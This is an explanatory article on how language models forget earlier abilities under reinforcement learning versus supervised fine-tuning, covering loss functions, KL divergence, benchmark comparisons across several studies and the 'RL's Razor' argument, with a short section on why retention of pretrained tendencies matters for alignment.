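# Forgetting and Retention of Prior Behavior under Reinforcement Learning and Supervised Fine-Tuning

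## What are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and forgetting?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after it has learned from a large body of text. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Because those weights also store everything the model learned earlier, a model that improves at chemistry questions may get worse at writing code, or stop refusing requests that it used to refuse. Researchers call such losses forgetting.

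Two kinds of fine-tuning are most common today. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that models forget less under RL than under SFT. Others dispute the size or cause of the difference.

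The problem is much older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described "catastrophic interference", in which a small neural network could lose almost all of one set of learned items while learning a second. Later remedies, such as elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, limited changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task.

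### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. For example, given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

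Those later stages are together called post-training. SFT usually comes first and teaches the question-and-answer format along with some basic skills. Preference tuning then adjusts style and tone to match human judgments of which of two answers is better, often through RL with a learned model of those judgments as the reward. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematical result or code that must pass tests. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert helped write, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand RLVR prompts.

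Real pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model with SFT on more than 100,000 worked solutions, then a long RL run, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, then more RL. So a released model may have gone through SFT both before and after RL, and a later stage could change behavior that an earlier one preserved.

An experiment on forgetting measures change from a starting model, which is the model as it was just before the training stage under study. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with between one and eight billion weights. All of these are "instruct" models, meaning that their developers had already post-trained them, although *RL's Razor* uses the word "base"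 for its starting model. These experiments therefore measure losses relative to a post-trained assistant and cannot detect anything that earlier post-training had already removed from the pretrained model.

### The two loss functions

It helps to treat the model as a policy: a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a quantity called the loss. In the notation of Shenfeld and colleagues, lightly adapted, the two losses are:

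$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over answers. In the SFT loss, the answers come from $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the source of the examples, which may be people, a larger model, or a filtered mixture. In the RL loss, they come from $\pi_\theta$, the model in training. The factor $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, which is positive when an answer scored better than the model's other answers to the same prompt and negative when it scored worse.

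The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. SFT therefore makes each token in the example answer more likely given the tokens before it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally leave the prompt out of it so that the model learns only from the answers. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is typically ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining.

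The RL version is a policy-gradient loss. Its sampling distribution also depends on $\theta$, but in practice the gradient is computed only through the log-probability term. Each sampled answer therefore gets an SFT-like update multiplied by its advantage, and a negative advantage reverses the update.

One difference between SFT and RL is who produces the answers used in training. An SFT example may be something the starting model would almost never have written. If the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the loss on that example is about 13.8, compared with 0.7 for an answer with a probability of one half, and training pushes the model strongly toward the unfamiliar text. Under RL, the model trains on its own samples, so a one-in-a-million answer will hardly ever appear and be reinforced. This also limits RL, because a model that never samples a correct answer gets no signal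 about what one looks like.

The other difference is that RL can lower the probability of a specific wrong answer the model has just given. SFT provides only examples to copy, and other answers become less likely just because probabilities must sum to one.

The two properties often travel together, but they need not. To tell their effects apart, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models with all four combinations:

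| Source of the answers | Raises good answers only | Also pushes bad answers down |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce: sample answers, train on the correct ones | GRPO |
| An outside source | SFT | SimPO: contrast outside correct answers with outside incorrect ones |

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the RL algorithm in most of the experiments on forgetting. DeepSeek introduced it as a cheaper relative of an older method that needed a second network to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another:

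$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ in a group of $G$. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem, of which two are correct and score 1 and six are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update. A clipping rule also stops an update from pushing an answer further once its probability has moved a set fraction in the intended direction. Many implementations penalize moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model, but developers of reasoning models now often omit this penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained without it.

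### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data are on-policy when the current model generated them, and off-policy when they came from another source or an earlier version of the model. Ordinary SFT is therefore off-policy, and textbook RL is on-policy.

In practice, RL training falls in between. RL systems commonly take several update steps on one batch of answers, and after the first step, those answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Large systems also generate answers on one set of machines and update weights on another, with a lag between them. This lag is hard to avoid with reasoning models, because a single answer can run to 10,000 or 100,000 tokens and waiting for the slowest one leaves expensive hardware idle. Lambert describes the working assumption of these systems as "nearly on-policy data is good enough for stable learning."

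SFT can also fall between on-policy and off-policy training. In a variant that Chen and colleagues call Self-SFT, the starting model writes the answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. These data are on-policy only for the first update, because the model then changes while the data stay the same.

On-policy training can also be done without RL. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compares SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning. In this method, the model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, which has the example answer in its prompt, supplies a target distribution at every token. The method doesn't use a score. Whether RL causes less forgetting than SFT is therefore a separate question from whether on-policy data cause less forgetting, and an experiment can answer one without answering the other.

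### KL divergence

Many of the explanations for forgetting turn on how far training has moved a model from its start. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$
\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}
$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result, so it is not a true distance. Two versions measure how far the trained model $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from the starting model $\pi_0$. Forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over the starting model's answers, and reverse KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$, averages over the trained model's answers.

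A prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, makes the difference visible. Say the starting model gives each half of the time, and after training the model gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. With natural logarithms:

- Forward KL: $0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$
- Reverse KL: $0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$

Forward KL is larger because B, the answer that training nearly eliminated, has half the weight in its average. Reverse KL gives B almost no weight because the trained model rarely produces it. If training cuts B further, to 0.1%, forward KL rises to 2.76, and it grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero. Reverse KL rises only to about 0.69, which is also its upper limit.

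If the model instead starts at 99% and 1% and training moves it to half and half, the two values swap. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive when training removes answers that the starting model used to give, and reverse KL is more sensitive when training introduces answers that the starting model rarely gave.

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers from the first distribution and averaging the difference in log-probability. They must also choose which prompts to use, and a KL figure means little unless those prompts are reported, because a model can drift a lot on chemistry questions and barely at all on requests for poetry.

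The literature also uses the same two names for something else. Chen and colleagues and Lambert describe SFT as minimizing forward KL and RL as minimizing reverse KL. In that usage the comparison is with a target policy $\pi^*$, the policy that training aims at. For SFT the target is the source of the examples, and the loss equals

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi^*),
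$$

where the entropy $H(\pi^*)$ does not depend on the model in training. For RL the equivalence holds when the objective includes a penalty, with weight $\beta > 0$, for leaving the starting model:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)
$$

The target here is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value that Chen and colleagues use, this factor is nearly 500 million times larger for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Almost all of the target's probability therefore lies on correct answers, which keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the starting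 model.

"Reverse KL" can therefore measure either how far the model is from its target or how far it has moved from the starting model. The claims that RL minimizes reverse KL to its target and that forward KL from the starting model predicts forgetting can both be true, because they compare the model with different references.

### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting is a fall in performance, or a change in behavior, on tasks other than the one in training. Chen and colleagues reduce it to two numbers. Write $\mathcal{A}(\pi, T)$ for the accuracy of a policy on a task $T$, with $T$ the new task and $T'_1,\dots,T'_M$ a set of others:

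$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gain} &= \mathcal{A}(\pi_\theta, T) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, T) \\
\text{drop} &= \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0, T'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_\theta, T'_j)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

If a model's score rises from 40% to 60% on the new task and its average score on other tasks falls from 70% to 66%, its gain is 20 percentage points and its drop is 4. The other tasks are mostly standard benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. Chen and colleagues add two safety tests because fine-tuning often weakens safety behavior. One tests the model on harmful requests, and the other on attempts to trick it into complying.

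An average score can hide where a model got worse. An average drop of 4 points over six tests could be a slight decline on every test, or a fall of 24 points on one and no change on the other five. The score on a single test can also hide losses. If, after training, a model gets ten questions wrong that it used to get right, and ten right that it used to get wrong, its score stays the same. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counts these two kinds of change separately.

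A fair comparison also measures how much each method forgets at the same gain. If one method yields a gain of 5 points with a drop of 1, and another a gain of 20 with a drop of 4, the first may have retained more simply because it learned less. This is easy to miss except in the limiting case that Joshi and colleagues point to, a learning rate of zero, at which a model learns nothing and forgets nothing. For the same reason, they picked new tasks on which the starting model had plenty of room to improve.

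No single run will land on exactly the right gain, so researchers train many models per method with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as learning rate and batch size. They then plot performance on the new task against performance on the old ones. The Pareto frontier is the set of runs that no other run beats on both counts. Suppose four runs of one method gain 10, 15, 14 and 20 points on the new task and drop 1, 2, 5 and 8 points on the old ones. The run that gained 14 is off the frontier because the run that gained 15 learned more and forgot less. The other three are on it, and the line through them shows how much more the model forgets for each further point of gain. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models this way and compared the frontiers for RL and SFT.

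A frontier includes only runs that somebody tried, so a method looks worse than it is if the search leaves out the settings under which it forgets least. Much of the dispute over SFT is about whether searches left out such settings.

### Why the question matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. One source of hope is the human prior, meaning the humanlike ways of reasoning, speaking and valuing that a model picks up from human-written text in pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a vast range of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If so, much of the assistant's character comes from people and fictional figures in the training text, which would make its behavior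 easier to anticipate. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete this account is and whether it will hold as training changes.

The main change in training is the growth of RL. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on RL for R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and Lambert reports that developers have since greatly increased the computing power they use for post-training. Geodesic Research, an alignment group, thinks that RL on long tasks "may be the most critical source of misalignment", and looks for starting models whose good tendencies persist through the rest of training. It is partly concerned that the reward can leave undetermined which behavior a model learns. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, two ways of solving a task earn the same reward, and under the exact average update, the one that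 is more likely at the start comes to dominate.

Studies of forgetting can help show whether the humanlike tendencies a model acquired in pretraining survive RL. If RL leaves most of the model unchanged, these tendencies might persist even through long RL training.

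## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

In most direct comparisons so far, RL has forgotten less than SFT, but the gap varies a lot. In some experiments RL lost almost nothing while SFT lost more than 30 points. In others RL lost about half as much as SFT, and on a few individual tests RL lost more than SFT.

### Learning one new task

Shenfeld and colleagues used RL and SFT to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, with the same prompts for both methods. In RL, an answer scored one if it was correct and zero otherwise. For two of the tasks, the SFT answers came from stronger models. The mathematics dataset had only final results, so they sampled up to 16 worked solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1 and kept one that reached the right result. This gave them solutions to 96% of the problems.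 For chemistry they did the same with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got a correct answer to every question.

They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks: HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, MMLU for general knowledge, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, IFEval for following instructions, and HumanEval for writing code.

The researchers searched separately for good SFT and RL training settings. The SFT search space had 80 combinations of learning rate, batch size, schedule and number of passes through the data. The search space for RL, which takes much more compute to run, had ten. The researchers then kept the models within two points of the Pareto frontier and fitted a smooth curve through them. The SFT search included no learning rates below 0.00001, and critics have since argued that lower ones matter.

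As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the six benchmarks stayed nearly level under RL but fell under SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task under SFT came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their earlier ability at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost it quickly as accuracy approached its maximum. The measured gap between the methods therefore depends partly on how accurate the model is on the new task when researchers stop training.

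The same pattern appeared in a simulated robot. The model, OpenVLA 7B, turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and its new task was to pick up a can. For SFT, the researchers recorded ten successful attempts by another robot model, RT-1, from each of 100 starting positions. For RL, they used a simpler method than GRPO, again rewarding only success. To measure forgetting, they tested whether the robot could still open and close drawers.

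A model can score lower on a benchmark without losing an ability, for example if it gives correct answers in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. To check for this, Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the models and examined their internal representations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They measured how well each trained model preserved the starting model's pattern of which paragraphs resemble each other. On a scale where one means no change, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well. SFT had therefore changed more than the form of the answers, but this measure does not show which abilities the change affected.

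Chen and colleagues used more models and reported exact gains and drops. Their three new tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a number game in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two safety tests. The SFT answers came from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. These are the results for their two larger models, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement:

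| Starting model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
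| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On instruction following, SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO in both models, so GRPO may have forgotten less there partly because it learned less. Learning less can't explain the Countdown results, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing on the other tasks. On general knowledge, the gains were within four points of each other, but the drops differed widely.

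Each drop is an average over five tests, so the table does not show whether safety behavior suffered more or less than mathematics. To test ordinary conversation, Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, which counts how often a model's replies to open-ended requests beat those of GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training. It won 23.5% after SFT on instruction following, 11.6% after SFT on general knowledge, and none after SFT on Countdown. After RL on the same tasks, it won between 41.2% and 43.1%. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT on Countdown, but only to 34.6% after RL. A fall to zero probably means that the model had stopped replying conversationally, since training on a number game is unlikely to erase that much knowledge.

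In the smaller models, Chen and colleagues also reported drops for Self-SFT, in which the model trains on correct answers that it wrote before training began:

| Starting model | New task | SFT drop | Self-SFT drop | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction following | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
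| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Instruction following | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | General knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT on instruction following, but slightly more on general knowledge. Training on answers in the model's own words was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting in these runs.

Other groups have found the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds and got similar results, though they also found SFT settings that matched GRPO's gain with almost no forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods using Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and science questions, and SFT again caused more forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), SFT lowered scores on two sets of arithmetic word problems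 and on science and engineering questions, while GRPO largely preserved them.

In some of these comparisons, RL also learns more slowly than SFT. *Mechanistic origins* reports this for science questions, and Zhihao Zhang and colleagues report it for jigsaw puzzles in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*. They chose jigsaws because existing pretraining data did not contain the task. SFT learned the task quickly but forgot a lot, while RL took longer and retained more. Because of this difference in speed, comparing the methods at equal gain on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues do with their frontiers, is more informative than comparing them after equal numbers of updates.

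### Learning several tasks in a row

Deployed models may need to learn one task after another, and small losses can then add up. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, studied this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text. They trained it on seven sets of questions about images, including science diagrams, photographs taken by blind people, geometry problems and pathology slides. To measure forgetting, they took the model's final accuracy on each task, subtracted the best accuracy it had reached since training on that task, and averaged the differences across tasks. A score of −10 means that the model's final accuracy on a task was, on average, ten points below its best.

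They also tested general ability at the end with MMMU (college-level questions with images), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture. ReMax and RLOO are RL methods that differ from GRPO mainly in what they compare each answer's score with. All figures are percentages, except that forgetting is in percentage points:

| Training | Final accuracy, seven tasks | Forgetting | MMMU | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
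|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| SFT | 54.0 | −10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | −2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | −2.1 | 53.7 | 45.1 | 88.2 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | −3.8 | 48.7 | 35.4 | 85.2 |
| SFT on all seven tasks at once | 62.9 | – | 47.8 | 33.2 | 84.9 |

On science diagrams, for example, SFT fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence, while GRPO fell from 95.6% to 93.0%. The order of training explains only part of SFT's losses. When Lai and colleagues mixed all seven tasks, SFT still lost 14.3 points on MMLU-Pro.

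RL did not always preserve performance, since ReMax lost 12.1 points on the same benchmark. But this loss appeared only when the model had to reason before answering, which is the setting reported in the table. When the model had to answer directly, it scored 41.0% after ReMax, one point more than before training. SFT lowered scores in both settings, from 47.5% to 30.6% with reasoning and from 40.0% to 30.1% for direct answers. Reasoning had raised the model's score by 7.5 points before training, but it added only 0.5 points after SFT.

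RL also learned less than SFT on pathology slides, where the model had the most to learn. The starting model scored 21.8%, SFT raised that to 62.2%, and GRPO raised it to only 41.3%. As with the single tasks, some of RL's stability may come from learning less, although GRPO still had the higher average across all seven tasks.

Lai and colleagues found a similar gap in shorter sequences of tasks. Over three tasks, a 3B model scored −4.4 on the forgetting measure with SFT and −0.4 with GRPO, and an 8B model scored −7.1 and −0.2. They also trained a text-only 7B model on school mathematics and medical licensing questions. It scored −10.4 or −8.7 with SFT, depending on which task came first, and −1.8 or −1.2 with GRPO. But in the main experiment, the learning rate for SFT was ten times that for RL, and the batch size was 24 for SFT and 512 for RL. Some of the gap may therefore come from these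 settings rather than from the training methods themselves.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object to Lai and colleagues' choice of tasks. Those datasets came out two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material, which could make the tasks easier to retain. Luo and colleagues assembled five tasks released between May and October 2025: questions from medical books, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They checked that the correct answers were less predictable for the starting model than those to the older tasks. Then they trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the five tasks in turn.

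The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks, first just after the model had trained on each and then at the end of the sequence. The last column gives the average loss on 11 other tests of image understanding, compared with the starting model:

| Model size | Method | Just after training (%) | At the end (%) | Loss (points) | Loss on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 15.1 |
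| 2B | GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| 4B | SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 14.6 |
| 4B | GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| 8B | SFT | 62.6 | 42.6 | 20.0 | 8.8 |
| 8B | GRPO | 66.1 | 56.6 | 9.5 | 4.7 |

GRPO still forgot only about half as much as SFT, but the loss was large. The 4B model ended at 15.3% on navigation, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. GSPO, a newer method related to GRPO, learned the tasks better in all three models but then lost about 14 points.

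On some tests RL did worse than SFT. In the 8B model, accuracy on questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) fell from 68.2% to 66.1% with SFT and to 43.3% with GRPO. On questions about everyday photographs (RealworldQA), it fell from 66.9% to 61.8% with SFT and to 42.4% with GRPO. But GRPO raised the model's score on a visual mathematics test from 50.8% to 66.2%. The average loss of 4.7 points includes both the two losses of about 25 points and this gain of about 15.

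The age of the tasks may not be why Luo and colleagues found so much more forgetting than Lai and colleagues, since the two studies also used different models and rewards. Luo and colleagues also built their benchmark alongside their own remedy, so they had reason to look for tasks on which ordinary RL does badly. The remedy penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it cut the 4B model's loss from 10.9 points to 2.4. Despite these caveats, their results are strong evidence against the idea that RL automatically protects earlier abilities.

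There is other evidence against the claim that RL forgets less. Meng Lou and colleagues (2026), cited by Luo and colleagues, found that RL can cause noticeable forgetting in classification. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that openly available reasoning models had become worse at perception and at staying faithful to their sources after RL. Results from robotics are more favorable to RL. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models learned a series of tasks through RL with little forgetting, but forgot a lot when trained with SFT instead.

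### Does the gap depend on model size?

Earlier research suggested that larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating SFT on the chemistry task with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with higher scores on the six benchmarks, but the trade-off did not change, and at every size high accuracy in chemistry came with a substantial loss of earlier ability. They did not repeat the RL runs at the larger sizes, so the experiment does not show whether RL's advantage persists in larger models.

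Chen and colleagues tested both methods at different model sizes. With SFT, the drops hardly changed between Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but they were larger for Llama at 8 billion than at 1 billion on all three tasks. With GRPO, the drops stayed below four points at every size. The small models used a learning rate 20 times higher than the large ones, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

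The model family seems to have mattered more. SFT lowered performance on instruction following and general knowledge much more in both Llama models than in the Qwen models. This is a little surprising because the SFT answers came from a Llama model, so one might expect them to be closer to what the smaller Llama models would already write.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models from three families, the largest with 80 billion weights, on legal and medical data. They found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. They mainly compared SFT with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't sample new ones. SFT caused the most forgetting, and preference optimization sometimes restored part of what SFT had removed. So RL is not the only method that causes less forgetting than SFT.

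Luo and colleagues found somewhat smaller losses at 8 billion weights than at 2 or 4 billion, for both methods. All the head-to-head results in the tables above come from models with at most 8 billion weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues describe the behavior of frontier-scale models as unknown.

### What the comparisons leave untested

The RL runs were short. Chen and colleagues made two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, or roughly 190 to 310 updates if their batch sizes are measured in prompts. They used at most eight GPUs, which would take about two years to match the GPU hours DeepSeek used on RL for R1. Shenfeld and colleagues made one pass through their data. We can't infer from little forgetting over a few hundred updates how much to expect over many thousands.

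The tasks were also narrow. Most had short answers that a program could check, such as a number or an option in a multiple-choice question. Developers now also use RL to train models as agents that write software or carry out tasks with many steps. In such training, a model produces much more text between rewards, and its behavior can change in more ways that the reward does not measure.

Much of the SFT in these studies trained models on the outputs of other language models. The results may not apply to SFT on long answers written by people, which could be closer to or further from what a model learned in pretraining.

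Nearly all the starting models were already instruction-tuned. A raw pretrained model can continue a text in many voices, and it could lose some of that variety without its scores on the benchmarks above changing.

Those benchmarks also cover only part of a model's behavior. After Thede and colleagues used SFT to train an 80B Qwen model on legal data, its scores for general knowledge and instruction following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. The main comparisons of RL and SFT mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and coding. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing character, with two safety tests and AlpacaEval, but none of these measures a model's values or how it treats the people it talks to.

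## Why would training on its own outputs keep a model close to its start?

Most tasks have more than one good answer, so a model can reach perfect accuracy in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL forgets less because it reinforces correct answers the model already gives, while SFT can pull the model toward correct answers it would rarely have written. They call this principle RL's Razor and support it with a short mathematical argument and several experiments.

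### The closest policy that is always correct

Take a single prompt with a finite number of possible answers. Let $p(y)$ be the current policy, $S$ the set of correct answers, and $p(S)$ the model's success rate, meaning the total probability it gives to correct answers. Suppose we sample many answers from the model and throw away the wrong ones. The answers that remain follow the distribution

$$
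q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \ \text{ for } y \in S, \qquad q(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}
$$

Filtering removes the wrong answers and leaves the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, among all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest reverse KL from $p$. The proof is short. An always-correct policy $q$ puts all its probability on $S$, where $p(y) = p(S)\,p(y \mid S)$. Therefore

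$$
\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y\in S} q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(S)\,p(y\mid S)} = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S).
$$

The term $-\ln p(S)$ is the same for every $q$. The other term is never negative and is zero only when $q$ is the filtered distribution, so the smallest possible distance is $-\ln p(S)$. This minimum is 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for a model that is right half of the time, and 4.6 nats for one that is right 1% of the time. On a hard task, even the closest solution can therefore be far from the starting model.

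As an example, say the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.4, B with 0.1, C with 0.3 and D with 0.2, and only A and B are correct. Each of these policies would then score 100%:

| Policy after training | Reverse KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|
| A 0.8, B 0.2 | 0.69 |
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | 0.92 |
| A only | 0.92 |
| B only | 2.30 |

The closest solution keeps A four times as likely as B, as it was at the start. The solution SFT reaches depends on its examples. If they all use B, SFT ends 2.30 nats from the start, more than three times as far as the closest solution. If 80% use A and 20% use B, SFT ends at the closest solution too.

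### Does RL reach the closest policy?

When a correct answer scores one and a wrong answer zero, the average policy-gradient update is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \ln p(y)\big] = p(S)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla \ln p(y)\big].
$$

The right-hand side is an SFT update on the filtered answers, multiplied by the success rate. RL with this score is therefore a series of small SFT steps toward the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled after each step.

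Shenfeld and colleagues formalize this idea in a convergence theorem. They model training as alternating between filtering the current policy's answers and finding the policy that best fits those that remain. Under certain conditions, this process converges to the policy closest to the starting model among the always-correct policies that the model can represent.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions. Each fit must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. The possible policies must also form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Neural networks do not form such a family, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this may prevent exact convergence. The theorem also assumes that every policy gives every answer some probability, so no policy is ever perfectly correct and the result makes sense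 only as a limit.

Small gradient steps also depart from the theorem, as the four-answer example shows. Suppose the model stores one adjustable number $z_y$ for each answer and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to one. With learning rate $\eta$, the average policy-gradient step is

$$
\Delta z_y = \eta\, p(y)\,\big(r(y) - p(S)\big).
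$$

On the first step, A's number rises by $0.4 \times 0.5\,\eta = 0.20\,\eta$ and B's by $0.1 \times 0.5\,\eta = 0.05\,\eta$. A would stay four times as likely as B only if both numbers rose by the same amount. With $\eta = 1$, the ratio goes from 4 to about 4.6 after one step, and later steps increase it further.

If the steps are very small, A is about 14 times as likely as B when the success rate reaches 90%, and about 67 times as likely at 99%. At 99%, the policy is 0.80 nats from the start, compared with 0.64 for the closest policy with the same success rate. Further training moves it toward a policy that produces only A, which is 0.92 nats from the start. The theorem doesn't apply because the errors in the fits shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

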